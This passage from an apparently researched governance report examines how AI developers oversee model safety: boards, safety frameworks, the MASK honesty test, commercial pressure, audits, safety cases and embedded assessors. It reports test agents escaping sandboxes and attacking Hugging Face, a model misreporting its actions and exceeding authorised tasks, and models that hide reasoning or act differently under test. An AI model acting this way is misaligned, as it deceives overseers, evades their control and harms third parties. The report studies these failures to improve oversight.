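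Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. It lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks it tracks, but is still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Until it does, directors have no published standard for deciding when either risk should trigger a pause.

### Meta and its controlling shareholder

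At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate a model's danger before safeguards are added. Once the safeguards are in place, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lets either of them ask for more tests, require better safeguards or approve the release, though another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director, who may find it hard to insist on a delay that the officer opposes. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework to these two managers and an internal governance team. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, requires the company to update its board on such reports every quarter.

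Meta has stronger rules on what it publishes. It promises to publish a report with each frontier release, covering how hard its testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, what access outside evaluators had, and any known problems that could make the test results a poor guide to real-world risk. A director who read it carefully would learn about some of the assumptions behind a result. But Meta promises the report only "in connection with the deployment", which may be too late for a director to stop the release. This matters especially when Meta publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because it can't reverse such a release.

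Meta says in the framework that its tests capture the "upper bound of risk", which could also give directors too much confidence. A director who took the phrase literally would have less reason to ask whether the testers had missed something. OpenAI, by contrast, treats its results as a lower bound.

According to the accountability section of the framework, Meta's board oversees "product and regulatory compliance". The section doesn't specify a committee or commit Meta to giving directors the test results. Compliance also covers less than safety does. For example, the developer in the invented case broke no rule by testing only in English.

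Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes. This makes Meta a "controlled company", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026). Stock exchanges exempt such companies from the usual requirement to have a majority of independent directors. Meta directors who disagree with a release can question managers, vote against Zuckerberg and even outvote him, but he can replace them at the next election, so their best hope is usually to persuade him. OpenAI's directors did not face this threat in 2023, because Altman had no shareholder votes with which to remove them.

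His control could also help safety, because he can accept a delay that other shareholders dislike. In September 2026 he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. But his control protects safety only as long as he takes the danger seriously.

Shareholders can also try to change how a board oversees AI, for example by proposing that a committee take responsibility for it. In the United States such proposals are usually requests, so directors may refuse them even if a majority votes in favour. At a controlled company, the result can also understate support among other shareholders. If a founder with 55 percent of the votes opposes a proposal that receives 18 percent of all votes, the proposal has won 40 percent of the other votes (18 ÷ 45), assuming every shareholder voted. Results at Alphabet need similar care because its founders hold shares with ten votes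 each.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, on 2 February 2026. SpaceX went public in June. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class B shares have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk controls the Class B vote and that only that vote can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. The Council of Institutional Investors objected that the extra voting rights have no expiry date (CII, 2026).

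SpaceX is also a controlled company. Its *Compensation and Nominating Committee Charter* (2026) relies on the exemption that allows directors who are not independent to sit on that committee. The audit committee has no such exemption. An *Audit Committee Charter* that appears to be SpaceX's makes the audit committee responsible for overseeing risk management, "including data privacy, data security and artificial intelligence".

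If the charter is SpaceX's, Musk's company has given AI risk to the one committee that must be fully independent of management. That is an advantage, although the committee also oversees the outside auditor and internal audit. Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist and former chief financial officer of PayPal, joined the committee in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia's Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). His background prepares him better for financial questions than for questions about the assumptions behind a safety test.

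The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June covers governance in two sentences and doesn't name an oversight body or the person who approves a release. xAI promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and to consider how reliable its tests were. It assigns individual risks to "risk owners", who watch for incidents through internal tests, employees, users and public comments on X, the social network that SpaceX owns along with xAI. The public can't report problems with a model that only xAI's staff have used.

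### A limit on dishonesty

Earlier versions of xAI's framework included a numerical limit on lying. The August *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) allowed the release of a model only if its dishonesty rate on the MASK test was below 50%. In December, xAI (2025) kept this limit in the renamed *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*.

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is meant to separate honesty from accuracy. Testers ask a model a question neutrally and then put it under pressure to lie. Suppose a model answers, when asked neutrally, that a toy contains lead. Testers then tell it to act as the manufacturer's spokesperson and protect sales, and it answers that the toy is free of lead. The model has lied, because it contradicted what it seems to believe. If it had wrongly answered both times that the toy was free of lead, it would have been mistaken but not dishonest.

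A low rate indicates safety only if the model's neutral answers show what it really believes and it behaves the same way outside the test. A model that told the same lie in both conditions would look mistaken rather than dishonest. xAI acknowledged in December that models may change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

Test results can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. xAI uses it to tell its models not to deceive people. A reader of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post about the August framework, pointed out that business customers can write their own system prompts. If xAI ran MASK with its own instructions, the result would not apply to customers who had replaced them.

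The most doubtful assumption is that this kind of honesty protects people from losing control of a model. The post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. A model that hides its actions from its developer may be doing so without anyone's instructions, unlike a model that lies because it was told to act as a spokesperson. The criticism is mostly right, but a high dishonesty rate would still be a useful warning, because a developer has less reason to trust what a model says about its own work if it lies readily under mild pressure.

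Even if all these assumptions held, half would be a very lenient limit. A model that lied in 499 of 1,000 cases would have passed. The average also doesn't show what the model lies about. If 50 of the 1,000 questions were about the model's own mistakes, and it lied in answer to all of those but no others, its rate would be only 5 percent.

In December xAI also had a limit for dangerous biology and chemistry. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, which is close to the pass mark in the invented refusal test. The company planned to add more numerical limits, but the June 2026 framework contains none and no longer includes MASK.

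Losing the MASK limit makes little difference to safety by itself, since a very dishonest model could have met it. But anyone could see that the limit was weak and say so, and a director could have checked a result against it. xAI now refers to risk tiers and safety margins without publishing figures for them, so outsiders can't judge whether its standard has become stricter or looser.

### The four compared

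The table covers what the companies have published about who decides. Someone may have stopped a release even where the last column lists no evidence of it.

| Developer | Decider | Named oversight body | Right to stop a release | Published evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet directors | The forum must approve releases | None in the framework |
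| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | The board, for compliance | The deciders can withhold approval | A delayed Muse model, by Zuckerberg's account |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | The board; no committee named in the framework | The officers can withhold approval | None in the framework |
| xAI | Not named in the framework | Apparently SpaceX's audit committee | Not assigned to a named person or body | None in the framework |

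Outside reviewers also see large differences between these companies. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth to fourth place and xAI down from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave its highest grade to Anthropic, partly for transparency. The ranking depends partly on how much a company publishes, so a company that briefs its directors well in private could still rank low.

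Directors could get better information without any change in voting rights. Microsoft's directors could ask for the statements of assumptions that staff already write, and Meta's could ask to read each safety report before the release.

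## Commercial pressure on internal review

AI developers earn nothing from a new model while they hold it back for more tests. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites people familiar with the figures who said OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026. Much of the growth followed the release of GPT-5.6 five weeks earlier. If a new model adds $8 billion a year, each extra month of testing costs about $670 million in sales.

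Commercial pressure can affect a safety review even if nobody orders a reviewer to ignore a danger. It can shorten the tests, influence people who own shares in the developer or do business with it, and lead executives to reorganise the safety staff. It can also make a competitor's carelessness seem like a reason for the developer to relax its own standards, or influence the choice between two reasonable ways of analysing the same results.

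### Launch dates

Most of the evidence on shortened testing comes from anonymous employees. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date set by executives. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

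OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. In the Preparedness Framework it published that month, the company said it could now release better models more often and therefore needed tests that could keep up, with periodic deeper checks on whether those tests were sound.

A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, since a computer can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But an automated test covers only what its designers thought of, so it is likely to miss the kind of abilities that people discover after two months of exploring. The best way to measure the difference would be to give the same model a short test and a long one, and count what the short one missed. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

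### Shares and business ties

Many employees of AI developers own shares, so the people who write a safety report may lose money if it delays a launch. OpenAI recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares, and ETV Bharat reported that a public offering, possibly in 2027, could value the company at up to $1 trillion. An engineer with most of her savings in OpenAI's shares has reason to hope that a worrying result is a mistake, and she may check it more sceptically than a reassuring one.

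Directors can have interests of their own. Not For Private Gain lists business ties for six of the ten people who sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board in early September 2026.

| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Holds investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
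| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. All ten people in the table except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Eight of those nine directors are independent if only employees and managers are disqualified, because Altman is the only one who works for OpenAI, but only three are independent if every tie in the table counts.

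A tie suggests an incentive, but no public evidence shows that any of these six people changed a safety decision because of one. The incentives can also conflict. Taylor's company benefits from getting better models sooner, but would suffer if a model misbehaved in front of its customers. Of the four members OpenAI named to the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, only D'Angelo appears in the table. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing its conflict-of-interest policy and the names of the directors it considers independent. Not For Private Gain also calls for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights will survive a public offering.

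### The Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its share offering, after Altman asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

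OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told the news site TNW that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story and that neither side disputed the new division of work. They disagree about whether people working on separate subjects under one head of safety are still a team.

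TNW also gives the argument for spreading the work. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, because the people who write the assessments aren't those closest to the models. A specialist who sits with the engineers can hear about a problem before anyone writes it down. In the hypothetical case, such a specialist might have heard about the Portuguese result.

However, some dangers involve more than one subject. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warned that a model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder for the company to track. The attack on Hugging Face came close to this description. Somebody has to combine the findings on each subject, and under the new arrangement that duty seems to fall mainly on Jain and the Safety Advisory Group.

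The reported break-up cannot explain the attack, because it came weeks after OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July. Staff turnover is harder to rule out as a cause. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in 2024 and its mission alignment team in February 2026. Dylan Scandinaro had run Preparedness for about five months before he moved to work on self-improving AI. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) lists four other senior people in safety and related work who left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Each departure removes someone who knows what earlier tests assumed. Commercial pressure could explain these changes, but so could a research programme that changes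 quickly.

TNW proposed judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it, and OpenAI announced one in September.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI has good reason to worry about its competitors. Anthropic's annual revenue reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, growing much faster than OpenAI's. OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks openly allow the companies to take competitors' weaker safeguards into account, and Anthropic used similar reasoning when it changed its policy on pausing.

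Supporters of such clauses argue that a strict filter inconveniences honest users and prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The main objection is that small additions to risk accumulate. Suppose developers release models in turn, and each is allowed to increase the total risk from existing models by up to 10 percent. After ten releases, the total could be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original risk.

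OpenAI limits this effect by promising to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's even if it relaxes them. Two companies that each made this promise could not push each other's standards down, but a third company with very weak safeguards could pull both down to just above its own level. OpenAI would have to announce any relaxation and doesn't appear to have done so, which is some evidence that it hasn't used the clause. Fear of competitors can still influence a decision even if the clause is never used, for example if executives accept a doubtful test result because another company is about to release a model.

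### Choosing among five analyses

Suppose a developer has finished a hacking test and its analysts must decide how to score it. They could count the attempts in which the model cheated or discard them, leave out the practice networks that crashed, or give more weight to the most realistic networks. Five different analyses seem defensible, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them clears it is

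1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A manager who picks an analysis after seeing all five results could therefore find a favourable one for about two unsafe models in five. A director who questioned the chosen analysis would find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is that she never saw the other four. A team will make the same mistake in good faith if it accepts a welcome result at once but rechecks an unwelcome one until a better method turns up. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on a single choice of analysis.

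If the developer names one analysis before the test begins, the manager no longer gets five tries, and the chance of a wrong clearance returns to 10 percent. There is some evidence from medicine that this works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American trials of heart disease treatments reported a significant benefit before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed in medicine over those decades, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

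A plan can turn out to be wrong, for example if a test contains impossible tasks. The analysts can then report the planned result next to the new one and explain the change.

Real analyses are not independent, because they all use the same model's attempts on the same networks. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a shared fault, such as practice networks that don't resemble real ones, leads all five analyses to clear the unsafe model, and that each analysis is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall. The chance that at least one clears the model is then about 28 percent, compared with 41 percent if their errors were independent and 10 percent if all five always made the same errors. A manager therefore gains less from choosing among the analyses when they share more of their errors.

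But overlapping errors are a problem for a cautious developer that releases a model only when all five analyses find it safe. If the errors were independent, all five would wrongly clear an unsafe model once in 100,000 cases. With the shared fault, they would do so about once in 20. Unanimous results can therefore be far less reassuring than they look, and a new test with different weaknesses is more useful than another analysis of the old one. Requiring unanimity would also hold back 41 percent of safe models if each analysis independently rejected 10 percent of them.

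### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, which is evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine a developer's decisions. After discovering the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. It wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covered.

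*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) connected the pause with the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI also cited preliminary evidence about Astra, which it had disclosed on 7 August. That evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, and Astra had played no part in the attack. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework then required a slowdown.

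Internal review therefore probably caused the slowdown on Astra, while the wider pause followed from both the tests and the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the test results alone would have led to the wider pause if the company had not just embarrassed itself in public. The restraint was also short, as OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). If the safeguards were ready by then, OpenAI had no reason to wait longer, but the episode doesn't show what executives would do if a model needed a six-month delay.

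The September pause began with another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline exploited a fault in the DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that an employee began to examine the alert three minutes later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It later said the halt lasted 11 days.

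An incident caused this pause, but people inside OpenAI noticed it and acted without waiting for a complaint. In June, staff had let a test continue after a similar alert. The response this time was still slow by the standard of OpenAI's 30-minute rule for highest-priority alerts, although it is unclear whether this alert had that priority. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

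By September, members of Congress had demanded answers about rogue agents, and Dario Amodei and Altman had both publicly supported slower development. This outside pressure could hardly have determined what staff did in the first few hours, but it may have influenced how widely OpenAI extended the halt and how openly the company described it.

### A shelved model and a delayed one

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September because internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

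Of the recent cases, this one reflects best on internal review. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that escaped on 20 September, and no outside victim had complained about it. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to give up a new product. OpenAI has not explained who made the decision or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part. But the committee could have tried to stop this kind of release, and its chair had testified in May to two earlier requests for delay.

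The case is weaker evidence that safety can override commercial interest, because the faults also made the product worse. A business that asks an agent to tidy its files doesn't want it to contact outside services without permission and then misreport its actions. A harder test would be a model that served its customers well and endangered only other people. The new model did have advantages, since it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, and OpenAI continues to work on the underlying model.

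Less is known about Meta's delay. Mark Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that Meta had held back Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies the delayed product as Meta's personal AI agent. Zuckerberg said Meta had done this as part of its everyday work, without calling on other companies to do the same first. He mentioned the delay while arguing that each company could set its own safe pace, and did not describe a test result, an incident or a director's objection that led to it. If his account is right, internal review caused the delay, but his account is the only evidence for this. Technical problems also delay products, and a company may prefer to call such a delay caution.

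### When money favours safety

Zuckerberg believes that commercial interest and safety mostly align. He argued that people will not use agents that disobey them, and that developers face heavy legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, expects market pressure to hold companies to account. Investors may have a similar interest, since a scandal or a lawsuit can reduce a company's value more than a delayed launch.

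The argument is strongest when customers suffer the harm themselves and can see what caused it, as with an agent that ignores instructions. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, such as Hugging Face, which had no chance to choose a more careful tester before OpenAI's agents broke in. Liability can correct this only if victims can trace the harm to a developer and prove it.

Very large harms create a further problem, because a company cannot lose more than it has. The share buyback valued OpenAI at $852 billion. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $50 billion, but shareholders' expected loss would be at most about $8.5 billion. A company that compared only its own gains and losses would take the risk for any benefit above $8.5 billion. Investors can also sell their shares before a rare disaster. Commercial interest therefore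 protects much better against common, visible faults than against the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address.

### Distortion or ordinary error

A missed warning looks much the same whether commercial pressure or an honest mistake caused it, but honest mistakes should also sometimes delay the release of a safe model. Suppose a developer changed its scoring method ten times after seeing the results, and every change made release easier. If each change had been equally likely to make release easier or harder, the chance of this would be about one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰).

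Even a pattern of errors that favour release would not prove commercial distortion, because technical faults in tests of dangerous skills, such as network crashes, also tend to make a release easier. It would be fairer to compare decisions made shortly before a planned launch with similar decisions made when no launch was near. If commercial pressure is distorting reviews, analysts should make more changes that favour release as the date approaches, and demand stronger evidence for bad news than for good. Honest errors should be about equally common at both times, unless tired or hurried staff make more mistakes. If a launch deadline causes the hurry, those mistakes still have a commercial origin, even though they are unintended.

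The attack on Hugging Face fits neither pattern neatly. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of it, so a launch date for that model can't explain why staff restarted the test on 7 July. They may still have felt pressure to keep research moving. Investigators would need to know what the staff believed about the danger, whether anyone mentioned the cost of waiting, and how they had handled similar alerts when less was at stake. Commercial pressure would be the better explanation if the staff understood the risk and restarted because a delay was expensive. But if they had never heard about the earlier escapes, they could have made the same decision without a commercial motive.

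## Internal audit and outside assessors

Large companies in other industries employ people to check whether the reports that reach the board are sound. An *internal audit* unit tests a company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Outside assessors can do similar work with more independence, but they see only what the company lets them see.

### The three lines

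Many companies divide responsibility for risk using the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the teams that make the product and are responsible for its risks. At an AI developer, these teams train, test and release models. The second line is specialists in fields such as security and compliance, who help the product teams but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of daily operations so that it can judge the other two.

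In the hypothetical biological weapons test, the first line wrote the 1,000 requests and the second line confirmed that the 98 percent refusal rate exceeded the required 95 percent. An internal auditor would ask how the first line had chosen the requests, learn that they were all in English and tell the committee.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that AI developers should have internal auditors who report to the board. Part-time directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells directors how far they can trust that report. Auditors could examine how a developer decides which tests to run, sit in on discussions of the results, and check whether staff follow the safety framework in practice or treat it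 as a formality. They could also receive complaints from employees who don't trust their managers but don't want to go outside the company.

Some of this work is simple. An auditor could have checked the paperwork to see whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved three additions to GPT-4, without waiting for Helen Toner to ask. Schuett thought it was hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed about Sam Altman's dismissal.

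Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. They are weak evidence for AI developers, partly because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. The internal audit model is also especially popular in finance, where JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank still misjudged their risks.

Schuett, relying on public information, found no leading AI developer that seemed to have an internal audit function. Microsoft has since named internal audit in its safety framework, and SpaceX's audit committee apparently oversees an internal audit unit. Such units are standard at listed companies, so Alphabet and Meta very probably have them, but they may focus on accounts and never review tests for dangerous skills. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced an internal audit unit for safety. *How frontier AI companies could implement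 an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) found little evidence that any outside check on AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

### Cost, expertise and false comfort

Audits take up researchers' time and can delay a release. Gomez and colleagues judge that audits of the models themselves are the most expensive and disruptive, and go out of date the fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, cost less because ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills. Audits of governance, including who can escalate a problem and who can stop a release, are the cheapest and stay valid longest. The failures before the attack on Hugging Face were mostly in systems and governance, the two areas that are cheaper to audit. Agents shared a login to a server, nobody ran the monitors,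 and the people who restarted the test hadn't heard what others knew.

Keeping up with new models is a harder problem. Major models appear about every 110 days, so a company will replace its best model about three times between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing some controls continuously and others less often.

Few people understand both AI and auditing. A developer could train auditors in AI, train AI specialists in auditing, or employ a head of audit who brings in outside experts for technical work. The last option keeps someone inside the company who knows what to examine and which experts to consult.

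Managers can also capture auditors informally, for example by befriending them or influencing their careers. The audit may then do harm, because directors who believe that somebody has checked a claim will stop asking about it. Schuett notes that a company may gain more from being seen to have an outside audit than from its findings. The risk of false reassurance grows when several groups each check a part, because all of them may leave out the same thing.

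### Checking an assumption

An auditor can check every step of a procedure and still miss a false assumption. If a developer's monitor missed a fifth of its agents' work, an auditor who reviewed only the procedure, as in Anthropic's yearly outside check, would find everything in order.

The auditor could test the assumption that the monitor covers every agent session by picking 20 sessions at random and looking for each one in the monitor's records. This would take an afternoon, and if a fifth of all sessions are missing, it would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.8²⁰). The auditor has to pick the sessions from the company's computing records. The monitor's own records contain only the sessions it captured, so a sample of any size from them would show nothing missing.

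The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they apply independent methods. Even in a confirmatory assessment, reviewers can challenge an assumption if they are sceptical enough. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it concluded that a staff survey the company relied on gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's size and how its questions were framed.

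### A safety case for one claim

A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use it to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. Unlike a test score, a safety case shows what a claim depends on, so a reader can challenge each part separately.

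Suppose a developer claims that "test agents cannot reach the internet", as OpenAI's staff believed before July 2026. A short safety case might look like this.

| Assumption | Evidence | Result that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Every test runs inside a sandbox. | A comparison of all running tests with the list of active sandboxes | One agent running outside a sandbox |
| No shared service offers a way out. | A map of every service the agents can contact, and attempts to escape through each | One connection to an outside computer |
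| Agents cannot take control of the barriers. | Attacks on the barriers by experts and by the most capable model | An unauthorised account or administrator access |
| The barriers have not changed since the last check. | A log of changes, with a new check after each | A change that nobody checked |
| If a barrier fails, staff will notice and stop the test. | Drills in which staff stage a harmless escape without warning the people on call | No alert, or a test that continues after one |

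Events in 2026 overturned most of these. Anthropic and Meta accidentally ran tests without a sandbox, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared server, which they took control of. If OpenAI's staff had been given this table in June, along with a rule to stop the test after any result in the last column, they would not have had to decide whether hacking was normal behavior in a test of hacking.

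A safety case can still omit something important. The agent that escaped in September got out through DNS, a route that a hurried author could easily overlook. Tests may also run on an outside firm's computers. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models at two of its outside testers had acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. ITPro attributed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to misconfigurations at a single testing firm, Irregular. A developer that hires an outside tester therefore also takes on that tester's assumptions, and several developers may be relying on the same ones.

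The word "cannot" is also too strong for any evidence of this kind. If 300 attempts to escape all fail, the true chance of escape could still be one in 1,000 per agent. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. With that many agents, the chance of at least one escape would be

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

One escape may be enough, because an agent that finds a way out can tell the others.

OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation for frontier training runs extended safety cases from finished models to models still in training. A safety case for training is harder to keep accurate because the model changes while the case is in force. If the model increasingly exploits weaknesses as training proceeds, as happened in one of OpenAI's runs, an argument that was sound at the start may no longer hold by the end. The developer also writes the case itself and wants the run to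 continue, so somebody independent needs to check it for omissions.

### Anthropic's pledge and METR's six researchers

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to some internal models, data and staff. On 12 September 2026, in his essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such assessors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

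The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies at first wanted considerable control over what assessors could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

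METR is the only assessor with this much freedom. Anthropic is creating two lower tiers, one for assessors who can publish without its approval but receive less information, and another for narrow investigations that need approval. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Even METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Excluding architecture could matter for safety. If Anthropic built a model whose design hid some of its reasoning, as Astra's reportedly does, assessors who couldn't ask about the design might trust a monitor that misses that reasoning.

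Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up. At a company of about 5,300 employees, each of the six would have to cover the work of nearly 900. The comparison also falls short because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Even legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight, since Silicon Valley Bank failed under supervisors who had them.

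### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The terms below come mainly from descriptions by OpenAI and the assessors, which thezvi quotes at length. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves staff contacts |
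| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential material | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's tests of whether a trained model behaves as intended? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | Nothing on models that only OpenAI's staff use | Six weeks; a second study of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027 |
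| Goodfire | Can analysis of a model's internal workings expose and correct problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that tough tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Any of these could prove false. If the fourth is false, the evidence for the third is weaker, because a model that can hide its reasoning could make attempts that go undetected.

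Transluce's second study may matter most to a board, because OpenAI plans to show the outside assessors how test results influence decisions to release a model, which companies seldom reveal.

### A first phase or a broken promise

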